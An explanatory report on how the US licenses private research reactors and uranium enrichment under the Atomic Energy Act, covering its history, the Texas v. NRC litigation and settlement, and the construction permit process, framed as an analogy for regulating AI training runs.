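# Atomic Energy Act licensing of private research reactors and uranium enrichment, and what it implies for AI training

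## From government monopoly to licensed private use

The US government licenses private nuclear activity, from university reactors to uranium enrichment plants, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. According to ELR's summary, *Atomic Energy Act (including the Price-Anderson Act)*, nobody may manufacture, acquire, possess or use the kinds of facility the Act covers, including reactors, without a federal licence, with limited exceptions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency, grants or refuses the licences.

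Unusually, anyone who wants a reactor must get a licence before building it, even if they don't plan to sell anything, and even if the reactor would give off less heat than a torch bulb. A carmaker, by contrast, may build a prototype and drive it on a private track without federal review, because the rules apply when the car goes on sale or on the road.

The timing also makes the system relevant to artificial intelligence. An AI model is produced by a training run, a long computation on many chips. Some of the dangers people fear from these models could arise during the run or in the months before release, and a rule that applied only at the point of sale would come too late for those. Whether the nuclear rules could apply to AI depends on how they work, which in turn depends on some physics.

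### Uranium, enrichment and reactors

Natural uranium is almost entirely a mixture of two isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different weights. About 99.3 per cent is uranium-238, and the other 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which splits readily when a slow neutron strikes it. Each split, or fission, releases energy and two or three neutrons, which can split other atoms. When an average of exactly one neutron from each fission causes another, the chain reaction sustains itself at a steady rate, a state called criticality. A reactor keeps the reaction in this state, while a bomb is designed to make it grow as fast as possible.

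Most reactors and all uranium bombs need a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium contains, and enrichment raises that share. Uranium-235 and the more common uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by weight, which differs by little more than 1 per cent. Modern plants do this by turning the uranium into a gas and spinning it in long chains of centrifuges. Fuel for ordinary power reactors contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and bomb material typically contains about 90 per cent.

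Despite the gap between those figures, enriching uranium for reactor fuel takes most of the work needed to enrich it for a bomb. Engineers measure this work in separative work units (SWU). They give each kilogram of uranium with a uranium-235 fraction *x* a value of (2*x* − 1) ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), add up the values of the product and the waste, and subtract the value of the feed. Producing one kilogram at 90 per cent from natural uranium, with 0.3 per cent left in the waste, takes about 193 SWU. About 137 of these are needed to get from 0.7 to 5 per cent, so a plant that makes only reactor fuel does about 70 per cent of the enrichment work that a bomb would need.

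A second route to a bomb is plutonium, which can also sustain a chain reaction. Uranium-238 in a reactor absorbs neutrons and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954) distinguishes source material from special nuclear material. Source material is the raw stock, which includes natural uranium, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment, thorium, and ores that contain enough uranium or thorium. Special nuclear material fuels reactors and bombs, and includes plutonium, uranium-233 (which reactors can breed from thorium), and uranium enriched in uranium-233 or uranium-235. The definition sets no minimum enrichment, so reactor fuel at 3 per cent falls in the same legal class as bomb material at 90 per cent. The regulator may add materials to either category.

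Reactors differ enormously in size and purpose. A power reactor makes heat to raise steam and drive a turbine. A research reactor is used for its radiation, mostly neutrons and gamma rays, as the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains in its *Backgrounder on Research and Test Reactors*. The heat it makes is an unwanted byproduct. Scientists scatter the neutrons off metals and proteins to learn their structure, and also use them to detect pollutants at a few parts per billion and make radioactive isotopes for hospitals. Many research reactors sit under about 20 feet of water in an open pool, where visitors can look down at the working core.

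Licensed research reactors produce between 0.1 watt and 20 megawatts of heat, compared with about 3,000 megawatts for a typical commercial power reactor. Their emergency planning zones, the areas where the owner must prepare to protect people from an accident, often extend no further than the reactor room.

### The monopoly of 1946

The first law restricted private industry much more than the present one does. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), title to all "fissionable material" in the country, roughly what is now called special nuclear material. Anyone who already owned some would lose it and receive compensation. The AEC also became the sole owner of the plants that produced such material, except for research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time.

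The law allowed the AEC to license an industrial use of atomic energy once it had become practical, but only after the AEC had reported on its likely social, political, economic and international effects and ninety days of congressional session had passed. In practice, the law created what *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) calls a virtual government monopoly.

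Congress wanted secrecy and a steady supply of weapons as relations with the Soviet Union soured. Buck (1983), in *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*, traces the decision to put development, production and control in a single agency to the plan for international control that the American delegate Bernard Baruch had just presented to the United Nations. The Soviet Union would not accept the plan, but Congress kept its structure in domestic law. Congress also wrote in the law's opening section that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society, and that the law would need revision from time to time.

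The 1946 Act exempted research and development from the licences it required for making and using atomic equipment, and it directed the AEC to distribute enough fissionable material for widespread independent work. The government controlled private laboratories through its ownership of this material. The AEC could lend it only in amounts too small for a bomb, and had to take it back from any borrower who ignored safety standards or used it for a purpose other than the one stated. The U.S. Congress also ordered frequent inspections of laboratories that produced their own fissionable material.

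### Private reactors, then private fuel

Eight years later Congress reversed course, for reasons that had little to do with electricity. Forecasters in the early 1950s saw no pressing need for nuclear power, but according to Walker and Wellock, officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first and gain prestige and allies. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". That December, President Eisenhower told the United Nations that this destructive force could also become a great boon. Industry, meanwhile, complained to Congress that secrecy made commercial work impossible.

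The 1954 Act let private companies own reactors under licence and opened much of the technical data to them, though secrecy rules remained for the most sensitive part, called Restricted Data. A company needed a permit to build a reactor and, once it was finished, a licence to operate it. Companies still had to lease the fuel from the government.

The new law was in one respect stricter on research than the 1946 Act. Congress removed the earlier law's general exemption for research and put research reactors in their own licence class. A university that had previously needed only a loan of nuclear material now also needed a licence for the reactor.

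The AEC offered to waive fuel charges for seven years and to do research in its own laboratories, and by August 1955 five companies or consortia had announced plans to build reactors. Most utilities held back because nuclear plants would clearly cost more than coal plants and nobody could rule out an accident. Attitudes changed in December 1963, when Jersey Central Power and Light ordered a large reactor for Oyster Creek, New Jersey. Buck describes this as the first time an American utility chose nuclear power on purely economic grounds, without government help.

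Leasing fuel from the government made little sense for a business of that kind. On 26 August 1964 President Johnson signed the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act, which ended eighteen years of mandatory government ownership of these materials. Congress phased in the change, making private ownership of power-reactor fuel mandatory by mid-1973. Enrichment stayed with the government for the time being, but from 1969 the AEC would enrich customers' own uranium for a fee.

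The 1964 law changed the basis of government control over the fuel in private reactors. Until then, the government owned the fuel and could recall it. Once it no longer held title, any requirement it placed on the owner, from guards to bookkeeping, had to rest on the licence and the regulator's powers.

### Splitting the regulator from the promoter

The 1954 Act had given the AEC three jobs: to make weapons, to promote nuclear power and to protect the public from it. Promoting nuclear power soon conflicted with protecting the public. Willard Libby, a commissioner, warned in 1955 that the great hazard was unnecessary regulation, which might kill the industry at birth. In 1956 a consortium led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that makes more fuel than it burns, on the shore of Lake Erie. The AEC granted the construction permit although its own panel of outside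 safety experts had reservations, which started a bitter dispute with its overseers in Congress.

The AEC first tried to fix the problem internally. It separated its regulatory staff from its operating staff in 1961 and moved the regulators to another Maryland town in 1963, but both groups still answered to the same commissioners. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The AEC's two successors, the NRC and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), opened on 19 January 1975, and ERDA became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC received 1,970 of the AEC's staff, and ERDA received 6,320.

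Historians at the Atomic Energy Commission's two successor agencies emphasize different reasons for its abolition. Walker and Wellock, at the NRC, stress that the commission lost public trust by both regulating and promoting nuclear power. Buck, at the Energy Department, accepts that criticism but thinks it mattered more that, in an energy crisis, one agency could no longer devote itself to one technology. Both accounts have support in the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), which lists energy research as the bill's first purpose, stronger nuclear regulation as its second, and the separation of regulator from promoter as an additional one.

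The committee also considered the risk that civilian nuclear material could be used in bombs. It noted that most commercial reactors used low-enriched fuel unfit for weapons, but that all of them produced plutonium, which could be used in weapons once a plant had extracted it from the spent fuel. By its count, the licensed private sector was already authorized to hold about a million pounds of plutonium and enriched uranium, roughly half of it weapons grade.

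The split left one large gap in the NRC's territory. The Energy Department regulates its own research and test reactors.

### What the Act covers, and why

Congress named two aims for this control throughout the statute: the common defence and security, and the health and safety of the public. The first concerns bombs and keeping their materials and secrets out of the wrong hands, and the second concerns radiation and accidents.

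The definitions of the facilities include both aims. A production facility is equipment that can make special nuclear material, or separate it from other substances, either in amounts that matter to the common defence and security or in a way that affects public health and safety. A plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel is a clear example. A utilization facility is equipment that uses special nuclear material, or atomic energy more broadly, and meets either of the same two conditions. This category includes reactors, though how small a reactor can be and still qualify is disputed. For both categories, the U.S. Congress left the regulator to determine by rule which equipment qualifies, and extended the definitions to important components made specially for that equipment.

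An enrichment plant is a production facility in ordinary English. A later amendment excluded such plants from the legal term for most licensing purposes, so they are now licensed under the rules for the materials they handle.

### Today's licensees

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission counted only 31 licensed research and test reactors in operation in November 2024, although the list beneath that figure adds up to 29. Universities and colleges own 24 of those 29. Federal bodies own three (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Geological Survey and a military radiobiology institute), the state of Rhode Island owns one, and Dow Chemical owns one in Midland, Michigan.

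Even fewer owners are strictly private: Dow, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Reed College and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Public owners also need licences, because the Act defines a "person" to include states, public institutions and most federal agencies.

As of 2025, only two plants were enriching uranium under NRC licences. Urenco, a British, Dutch and German group, runs the only commercial-scale one, a centrifuge plant at Eunice, New Mexico, that started up in 2010. Centrus Energy has run the other, a small demonstration line at Piketon, Ohio, since 2023 under contract to the Energy Department. It is on the site of a former AEC enrichment plant.

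## Which activities need a licence

A private firm can come under the Atomic Energy Act through the facilities it builds or the nuclear material it holds. Section 101 bans unlicensed utilization and production facilities, and also bans transferring, importing or exporting them without a licence. A firm needs a separate licence to receive special nuclear material (section 57) or source material (section 62).

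The rule on machines can apply before any nuclear material is on the site. The NRC defines a nuclear reactor as an apparatus "designed or used" to sustain a chain reaction, so the owner of a finished reactor needs a licence even if it has never held fuel. The rules on materials apply when the material arrives, whatever the owner plans to do with it. Someone who keeps a gram of enriched uranium needs a licence even if they own no machine.

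### Reactors and enrichment plants

A reactor needs permission both as a facility and for the nuclear material it uses, and the NRC usually grants both in one licence. The definition of a utilization facility covers equipment that uses special nuclear material and also equipment "peculiarly adapted for making use of atomic energy". The second phrase includes reactors that run on natural uranium, which is source material rather than special nuclear material. The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, ran on natural uranium.

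Congress removed enrichment plants from section 101 in 1990, so they are now licensed only under the rules on materials. A plant needs a licence for the natural uranium it takes in, which is source material, and for the enriched uranium it produces, which is special nuclear material. Congress also requires a licence for construction. Without that requirement, a company could build the whole plant and apply for a licence only when its first delivery of uranium was due.

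In most states, a state agency licenses source material under an agreement with the NRC. The agency also licenses special nuclear material in amounts too small to form a critical mass, the quantity needed for a self-sustaining chain reaction. In every state, only the NRC licenses reactors and enrichment plants.

### What a firm may do without applying

Neither set of rules covers calculation. The Act defines "design" broadly, to include plans, drawings, blueprints and the research data behind them, but section 101 applies to facilities, not to drawings of them. An engineer may simulate a complete reactor core on a laptop, including a meltdown, without the NRC's permission. Separate secrecy rules can apply to an enrichment design even at this stage, and export controls limit who abroad may see a reactor design.

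Mock-ups without nuclear material don't need a licence either. Reactor developers often build a full-size copy of the cooling system, with electric heaters in place of the fuel, to test whether the pumps and pipes behave as computer models predicted. Such a copy can't sustain a chain reaction and isn't designed to. But because the law covers equipment "designed or used" to sustain one, a mock-up that needs only fuel to become a working reactor may need a licence even before the fuel is loaded.

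Small amounts of uranium and thorium need no application either. The Act lets the NRC exempt quantities of source material that it considers unimportant, and the NRC has exempted any mixture that is less than 0.05 per cent uranium and thorium by weight, which covers most ordinary rock and soil. Above that level, a firm can often rely on a general licence, which the NRC grants to a whole class of people by publishing a rule. A firm that meets the rule's terms has the licence without applying.

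The NRC's rules (10 CFR 40.22) give companies, universities, hospitals and government agencies a general licence for small quantities of source material, for research or commercial work. The licence covers thorium and natural or depleted uranium. Since the NRC tightened the rule in 2013, a holder may have up to 1.5 kilograms at any one time in dispersible form, such as a gas, liquid or powder, and may receive up to 7 kilograms of it in a calendar year. For solid material that the holder leaves unaltered, the limits are 7 kilograms at a time, including any dispersible material, and 70 kilograms a year. Material counts as dispersible once the holder changes its chemical or physical form.

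These limits are far too low to supply enough uranium for a bomb. Making one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent takes about 218 kilograms of natural uranium, if the waste still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. Enrichment plants work with a gas, so the limit of 7 kilograms a year would apply. At that rate, a firm would need about 31 years to collect enough natural uranium to make that one kilogram, even with no losses.

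Enriched uranium has no comparable allowance. The general licences for special nuclear material are narrow, covering things like small sealed plutonium sources for calibrating instruments. Anyone else has to apply for a specific licence, which names the holder, the place, the material and the purpose.

The remaining exception is for laboratory work on enrichment. The NRC defines a uranium enrichment facility as one used for separating uranium isotopes, except laboratory-scale facilities that serve only experimental or analytical purposes. It gives no figure for "laboratory scale". A second part of the definition covers equipment capable of separating uranium isotopes and does not repeat the exception, so the exception's limits are not entirely clear. A cautious firm would ask the NRC before relying on it.

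The laboratory exception exempts a laboratory only from the special procedure for enrichment plants. It does not permit the laboratory to hold the material its experiment produces. If the experiment works, that material is special nuclear material, however small the amount and however slightly enriched.

### A start-up's progress

A company trying to design a better centrifuge does not need a licence while it is only modelling the rotor and gas flow on computers, if it has no nuclear material or facility, although it may already have duties under the secrecy rules.

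In the second year the company builds a few centrifuges and spins them, first empty and then filled with a heavy gas that contains no uranium. It can learn a lot about vibration, bearings and leaks, and can even test separation on the isotopes of another element, such as xenon. Because it has no nuclear material, it still doesn't need an NRC licence to hold any.

In the third year the company wants to try uranium. It buys 2 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants turn into gas. This contains about 1.35 kilograms of uranium, which is within the 1.5-kilogram limit, so the general licence covers the purchase and the company files no application. But the first successful run will split the gas into a depleted stream, which is still source material under the general licence, and a slightly enriched stream, with perhaps 0.8 per cent uranium-235 instead of 0.71. Under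 the plain words of the Act, the enriched stream is special nuclear material, so the company needs a specific licence before it runs the test, even though the product is small in quantity and useless for a bomb. The state will probably issue the licence, since the amount is far too small to form a critical mass.

In the fifth year the company plans a pilot plant with a hundred linked centrifuges, to show investors that the process works at a commercial price. The plant will hold far more uranium than the general licence allows, and its purpose is clearly not just experimental or analytical. It is therefore an enrichment facility, and the company must get an NRC licence before starting construction. The centrifuges may be identical to the ones in the laboratory, but the number of machines and the reason for running them put the company under a different licensing procedure.

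A reactor company would follow the same path for the first two years, with electric heaters in place of the harmless gas. Its bench test might be a subcritical assembly, a stack of uranium rods with a neutron source, which produces some fission but stops when the source is removed. Universities have used these assemblies for teaching for decades. The assembly isn't a reactor, because it cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, but the company needs a licence for the uranium if it has more than the general licence allows. The rules for the two companies differ at the next step, building a core that can sustain a chain reaction, because reactors have no laboratory-scale exception. The reactor company needs a permit before it builds the core, even one that will run at a tenth of a watt, unless the Energy Department authorises the project instead.

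The comparison with AI is already awkward at the first stage. Nuclear law does not require a licence for computer work because simulating a reactor exposes nobody to radiation, but an AI training run is computer work that directly produces the model people worry about.

### The 1956 rule and *Texas v. NRC*

Even the smallest reactors need a licence under a regulation, and whether the Act permits this has been in dispute since December 2024. The Act covers equipment that uses special nuclear material "in such quantity" as to matter for national security, or "in such manner" as to affect public health and safety. In January 1956 the AEC issued a rule specifying which equipment meets that description. The rule defined a utilization facility as "any nuclear reactor" except those meant mainly for making plutonium or uranium-233, which count as production facilities, so the two categories together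 include every reactor. The NRC inherited the rule and has since added one machine that is not a reactor, an accelerator-driven assembly identified by the docket number of its licence application.

Texas, Utah and a start-up called Last Energy sued the NRC in a federal district court in Tyler, Texas, on 30 December 2024. In the original complaint, the State of Texas (2024) objected to the cost of maintaining licences for research reactors at its universities and to the obstacles facing new power plants. Louisiana, Florida, the Arizona legislature and two more start-ups, Deep Fission and Valar Atomics, joined in April 2025.

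Of the companies in the case, Last Energy wanted to sell a reactor producing 20 megawatts of electricity inside a sealed steel container with walls twelve inches thick. Deep Fission planned to lower a 15-megawatt reactor down a mile-deep borehole and use the surrounding rock as containment. Valar wanted to start with a test reactor producing 100 kilowatts of heat and no electricity. The smallest reactor in the case, a 5-watt machine at Texas A&M University, was already running.

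The State of Texas' *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory Relief and Vacatur* (2025) gives the fullest version of their argument. The 1946 Act covered "any equipment or device capable of making use of fissionable material", and in 1954 Congress added the conditions about quantity and manner. The plaintiffs argued that Congress must have meant the new words to exclude something, and that a rule covering every reactor excludes nothing and so returns the law to its 1946 scope.

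A draft statement that the AEC prepared for Congress in May 1954 also supported the plaintiffs' case. In it, the agency welcomed the new definitions because they gave it "flexibility to exclude" equipment that was unimportant for security and safety, and it said that "certain small reactors" did not need licensing. Less than two years later, it issued a rule that included them all. According to the complaint, the AEC left no explanation for this and no record of public comments. The plaintiffs therefore made two administrative-law claims: that the rule exceeded the agency's authority, and that the agency had acted arbitrarily by never giving a reason. They asked the court to strike down the rule, order the NRC to write a new one, and declare that the universities' reactors and the companies' designs were not utilization facilities.

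The second claim looks stronger than the first. The 1954 statement shows that the AEC thought it could exclude small reactors, but that doesn't mean it had to. Congress also gave research reactors their own licence class in the same Act, so it plainly expected some of them to need licences. The words "determined by rule of the Commission" also expressly give the agency the power to decide. In June 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, but it accepted that Congress can expressly give an agency this kind of discretion. The agency must still give reasons for how it uses that discretion, and according to the plaintiffs the AEC gave none.

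The words "capable of" and "affect" also pose a problem for the plaintiffs. They judged each reactor with its safety features working, and said that Last Energy's container left no credible way for radiation to escape. But the Act's test is what a machine is capable of, and the core of a 20-megawatt power reactor could certainly affect public health if the container failed. Somebody has to check that it won't fail, and a licensing review consists mostly of such checks. This objection is much weaker against a 5-watt reactor, which builds up very little radioactive material, so the plaintiffs would have had an easier case if they had limited it to the universities.

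The NRC's motion to dismiss relied mainly on procedure, so it did not have to answer any of this. According to a summary by the law firm Haynes Boone, the NRC argued that the plaintiffs were in the wrong court. The Hobbs Act sends challenges to the NRC's final orders straight to the federal courts of appeals, and the NRC said this includes challenges to its rules on licensees' activities. It also argued that Texas had sued too late. Plaintiffs have six years to challenge a regulation, the definition dated from 1956, and Texas had been operating reactors under it since at least 1957.

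The argument about the court had a reasonable chance of succeeding. In June 2026 a federal district judge dismissed a suit by three anti-nuclear groups against the restart of the Palisades power plant in Michigan, because only a court of appeals could review the NRC's decisions (Michigan Public, *Federal judge dismisses lawsuit to stop Palisades nuclear plant restart*, 2026). But that case concerned exemptions and licence changes for one plant. The Texas plaintiffs argued that they should not have to become licensees, so they could have replied that a rule about who needs a licence is different from a rule about what licensees do.

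The six-year time limit was a stronger defence against Texas than against the companies. In *Corner Post* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the six years start when a regulation first injures the plaintiff. Deep Fission and Valar were founded in 2023, so under that reading they could still challenge a rule from 1956.

On the substance, the NRC could have pointed to a later law, the ADVANCE Act of 2024, in which Congress told the agency to work out how to license microreactors, the smallest power designs. Congress would have had little reason to do that if it thought microreactors needed no licence. The argument wouldn't have settled the matter, because Congress can tell an agency to license microreactors in general without deciding that every one needs a licence.

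### What a win would have changed

The law firm King & Spalding expected that a ruling for the plaintiffs would exempt Last Energy's design and the research reactors in the plaintiff states, and possibly other small reactors. Many people in the nuclear industry did not want this. Camacho (2025), in *NRC lawsuit could hand states power over advanced reactors*, reported fears that a win for the plaintiffs would hold back the industry, while the plaintiffs said it would encourage innovation. A company that hopes to sell one standard reactor across the country has reason to prefer a single federal regulator to fifty state regulators.

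The exemption would also have been narrower than either side's language suggested. The State of Texas and its fellow plaintiffs accepted that operators of exempt reactors would still face NRC oversight of their fuel, along with state regulation and export controls. Enriched fuel is special nuclear material in any reactor. States can license it only in amounts too small to form a critical mass, and a working reactor has to contain a critical mass, so the NRC would still have controlled the licensing of the fuel. The main gain for owners would have been in timing, because a company could have built its reactor without waiting for a section 101 licence and dealt with the NRC later, when it needed fuel.

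### The stays and the petition

The court never ruled on either side's arguments about licensing small modular reactors (SMRs), which are built largely in factories. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Lawsuit challenging NRC’s SMR licensing paused until September* (2025), the two sides began talking in the spring of 2025 and told Judge Jeremy Kernodle they had found possible ways to settle. On 30 June, he suspended the case until 29 September at their joint request. The pause continued into 2026 while the NRC rewrote many of its rules on President Trump's orders.

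Meanwhile, in May 2025, Last Energy sent the NRC a white paper on a sealed reactor with no openings in its containment and no access for maintenance. Its shielding would be thick enough that nobody standing nearby could distinguish the reactor's radiation from the natural background. According to Last Energy, the NRC replied on 25 June that it agreed in principle that a design that achieved this throughout its life would adequately protect the public. Without a formal application and the technical details, however, it said it would not confirm that Last Energy's design did so.

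That reply meant Last Energy would have to apply for a licence to show that its reactor was too safe to need one, since the NRC would examine the evidence only as part of an application. To avoid this, the company and the State of Florida asked the NRC on 22 January 2026, in their *Petition for Declaratory Order* (2026), to declare that the design was not a utilization facility. Florida said it was ready to start its own permitting process for the reactor.

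The petition repeats much of the lawsuit and adds a sharper argument about the word "quantity". The petitioners said that Congress had told the regulator to decide by rule how much nuclear material was significant, and that neither the AEC nor the NRC had named an amount in seventy years. They also cited a policy the NRC adopted in 1990 and withdrew in 1993, which treated some radioactive material as "below regulatory concern", meaning too low-risk to justify the effort of regulating it. The petitioners attributed the withdrawal to a dispute about waste disposal and said the withdrawal left the NRC free to exempt things from licensing.

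The petition asks for a great deal, given the facts. Counting only its electrical output, a 20-megawatt power reactor is four million times as powerful as the one at Texas A&M, and the claim that it is harmless depends on a container that the NRC had not yet examined. The petition made more sense as a legal tactic. State of Florida and Last Energy quote a passage from *Corner Post* in which the Supreme Court said that a regulated party may always ask an agency to reconsider an old rule and then appeal against a refusal. Such an appeal would go to a court of appeals and concern a new decision, avoiding both of the NRC's procedural objections in Texas.

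### The settlement of December 2026

The states left the case first, filing a notice of voluntary dismissal before any ruling, according to nuclear-news' *Details emerge on Valar's Utah plans* (2026), a repost of an American Nuclear Society report of 6 October. Such a notice normally leaves a plaintiff free to sue again. The report also says that the three companies told the court on 2 September that they were discussing what to do next.

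By then the companies had less need to win their lawsuit. Valar had said in the complaint that the NRC's rules were forcing it to build its first reactors abroad, but in June 2026 it started its 100-kilowatt reactor in Utah under an Energy Department authorisation. That autumn the department approved the safety analysis for Last Energy's pilot reactor in Texas, according to World Nuclear News' *Last Energy's Texas micro-modular reactor clears safety analysis* (2026). Last Energy also filed the first part of a construction permit application with the NRC on 20 October, according to the news site Freedom Bunker. The application was for a commercial reactor of the kind Last Energy had been telling the NRC needed no licence.

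The companies settled on 1 December 2026. The terms come from secwatch.observer's *Deep Fission, Last Energy, Valar settle NRC lawsuit* (2026), an automated summary of a notice that Deep Fission filed with the securities regulator, so the details may contain errors. The parties agreed to dismiss the case with prejudice, so the companies cannot bring the same claims again. The companies also gave up their claims about how the NRC had interpreted "utilization facility" in certain named proceedings, and the NRC admitted nothing. The day after the settlement, the NRC sent Deep Fission a letter promising to work in good faith on a way to license Deep Fission's reactor. No court can enforce that promise, and the letter does not guarantee a licence or a date.

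The 1956 rule therefore still stands, so the owner of a 5-watt reactor needs an NRC licence just as the owner of a 3,000-megawatt one does. No court has decided whether the rule is consistent with the Act, and companies that took no part in the case can still challenge it. The NRC could also narrow the rule, and the settlement leaves the companies in the case free to contest a reactor rulemaking that was still pending. That rulemaking may be the one described in Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, a broad revision of reactor licensing that the NRC proposed under a presidential order to encourage new nuclear power.

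## Licensing a research reactor before construction

Under NRC rules, anyone who wants to run a research reactor needs a construction permit and later an operating licence. The permit application can describe an unfinished design, but the licence application has to describe the reactor as built.

Most research reactors come under section 104c of the Atomic Energy Act, which covers facilities useful for research and development. According to the NRC's *Non-Power Production or Utilization Facility License Renewal* (2024), Congress used that section to tell the regulator to impose only the minimum regulation needed to promote the common defence and security, protect public health and safety, and permit widespread and diverse research.

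Under the clause, the NRC needs a better reason to keep a costly requirement with little safety benefit for a research reactor than for a power plant. It still cannot waive anything needed for safety, however small the reactor. The NRC cited the clause in 2024 when it abolished licence renewal for most research reactors. For the same reason, its reviews are less demanding for reactors with less power and less severe possible accidents.

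### Research or commercial

The type of licence depends on what a reactor does, regardless of who owns it. A commercial licence, issued under section 103, has extra requirements. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of experts, must review the application, and the NRC must hold a hearing even if nobody objects. The licence can last no more than 40 years.

For decades the dividing line appeared only in the NRC's own rules. A reactor was commercial if its owner devoted more than half of the annual cost of owning and running it to products, energy or services for sale. Congress put a looser test into the Act in 2019 and reworded it in 2024, and the NRC changed its rules to match on 24 April 2026. Under the NRC's *Cost Expenditure Criteria for Research and Development Utilization Facilities* (2026), a reactor used for research needs a commercial licence in either of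 two cases:

- more than 75 per cent of its annual cost goes on selling energy and other services combined
- more than 50 per cent goes on selling energy

Suppose a reactor costs $10 million a year to own and run. The owner spends $4.5 million of that generating electricity for the local grid, $2.5 million irradiating silicon for chipmakers, and $3 million on experiments. Energy sales account for 45 per cent of the cost and all sales for 70 per cent, so the owner can have a research licence. Under the old rule, the 70 per cent share would have made the reactor commercial. If the owner moves $1 million from silicon to electricity, total sales stay at 70 per cent but energy rises to 55 per cent, and the reactor needs a commercial licence.

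The 2019 test measured the share of costs that the owner recovered through sales, but since the 2024 rewording it has measured what the owner spends on each activity. Under the 2019 test, the reactor in the example would have failed if it sold its electricity for $6 million, because it would have recovered 60 per cent of its costs from energy. Under the current test, a high price for electricity can't turn a research reactor into a commercial one. The rule gives no method for dividing shared costs, such as operators' wages, so a reactor near one of the limits may pass or fail depending on how its owner divides them.

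Paid research does not count as a sale under either limit, so a company could earn all its income by testing other companies' fuel and still hold a research licence.

The limits may soon matter to Kairos Power, an American company developing reactors cooled by molten salt. Its Hermes 2 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, is due to supply up to 50 megawatts of electricity to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, according to Kairos Power (2026). The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* approving the plant described it as two test reactors, each producing 35 megawatts of heat. Together those would produce too little heat to generate 50 megawatts of electricity, so Kairos must have enlarged its plans since. Whether the plant can operate under a research licence will depend on how much of its annual cost is devoted to selling power.

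### The application

Kairos had already applied for a smaller reactor, Hermes, which would use molten salt to cool solid fuel and would produce 35 megawatts of heat and no electricity. Kairos began talking to the NRC in March 2018, according to BIC Magazine's *NRC accepts Kairos nuclear construction application*, and applied in September 2021. Abilene Christian University, a private university in Texas, told the NRC in March 2020 that it intended to build a reactor of up to 1 megawatt, and applied in August 2022. In its design, the uranium is dissolved in molten salt.

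The main document in an application is the preliminary safety analysis report. It describes the site, the planned reactor, what could go wrong and which systems would limit the harm. It also outlines how the owner would train staff and respond to an emergency. The applicant also submits an environmental report and must show that it can pay for construction.

The safety report must include a calculation of how much radiation an accident could release. Applicants usually assume a "maximum hypothetical accident", which is worse than any they think could really happen. For a research reactor, they must show that nobody outside the area the owner controls would receive more than 1 rem during the whole accident, about what an average American receives from natural sources in three years. The NRC took this figure from the Environmental Protection Agency, which does not recommend that people shelter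 or evacuate for smaller doses.

A reactor that fails this test can still get a licence as a "testing facility", but the NRC then judges it against a limit of 25 rem to the whole body and applies stricter siting rules. Until the 2024 rule, the distinction between research reactors and testing facilities depended mainly on whether the reactor's power exceeded 10 megawatts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which owns the only testing facility in operation, called that threshold arbitrary. The NRC conceded that it had no explicitly documented technical basis and replaced it with the 1-rem test.

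A university can do some of the building work without a permit. Under the NRC's rules, building a college laboratory for other uses does not count as construction, even if it has room for a research reactor. Before applying for a permit, Abilene Christian University asked the NRC to interpret this clause. The building meant to house its reactor already existed by March 2024, six months before the university got its permit, according to the NRC's *Abilene Christian University; Molten Salt Research Reactor; Environmental Assessment* (2024).

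### The staff review

NRC staff first decide whether an application is complete enough to review. Abilene Christian filed on 12 August 2022, sent more information in October, and learned on 18 November that the NRC had accepted the application for review.

The staff then review the safety report chapter by chapter. They audit the applicant's calculations, ask questions, and formally request anything they need on the record. The NRC's *Construction Permit Application Documents for the MSRR*, which covers the Abilene reactor, lists 25 sets of audit questions between February 2023 and January 2024. Six of the last sets, sent within five weeks, concerned damage to materials. In this design, the radioactive fuel flows through metal pipes as a hot liquid, so corrosion could cause a leak. The university revised its safety report twice and requested three extensions for answering formal questions.

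The staff don't need a complete design to recommend a permit, but NRC rules (10 CFR 50.35) require four findings:

- The applicant has described the design and its main safety features.
- The applicant will supply any missing details later, and they can reasonably wait.
- The applicant has a research programme for any safety feature that still needs one.
- There is reasonable assurance that this research will settle the open questions by the construction deadline, and that the reactor can run at the site without undue risk.

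### Environmental review and hearing

The NRC must also study a reactor's environmental effects. For Abilene, the staff wrote an environmental assessment, a shorter study to determine whether any effect could be significant. They examined subjects from groundwater to climate change, found that every effect would be small, and decided in March 2024 that a full environmental impact statement was unnecessary. The staff prepared a full statement for Hermes because it was a testing facility under the rules of the time.

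Hermes also needed a hearing, although nobody had challenged the application. It took place on 19 October 2023, according to the NRC (2023). Four commissioners had to decide whether the NRC staff's review was good enough to support a permit. They authorised the permit on 12 December, and the staff issued it two days later. For Hermes 2, the commissioners assessed the staff's review entirely through written documents, according to World Nuclear News' *Hermes 2 construction permits approved by US Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

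For a research reactor below the testing-facility class, the NRC only has to offer a hearing. It invited hearing requests for the Abilene reactor in January 2023, but its list of review documents shows no hearing. The staff therefore made the final decision without a vote of the commissioners.

### From permit to fuel

A construction permit sets a deadline for finishing the work but normally does not approve the design. In March 2026 the commissioners authorised a permit for a commercial plant in Wyoming under the same two-step procedure. They stressed that the decision "does not constitute approval of the design", according to POWER's *A Historic First*.

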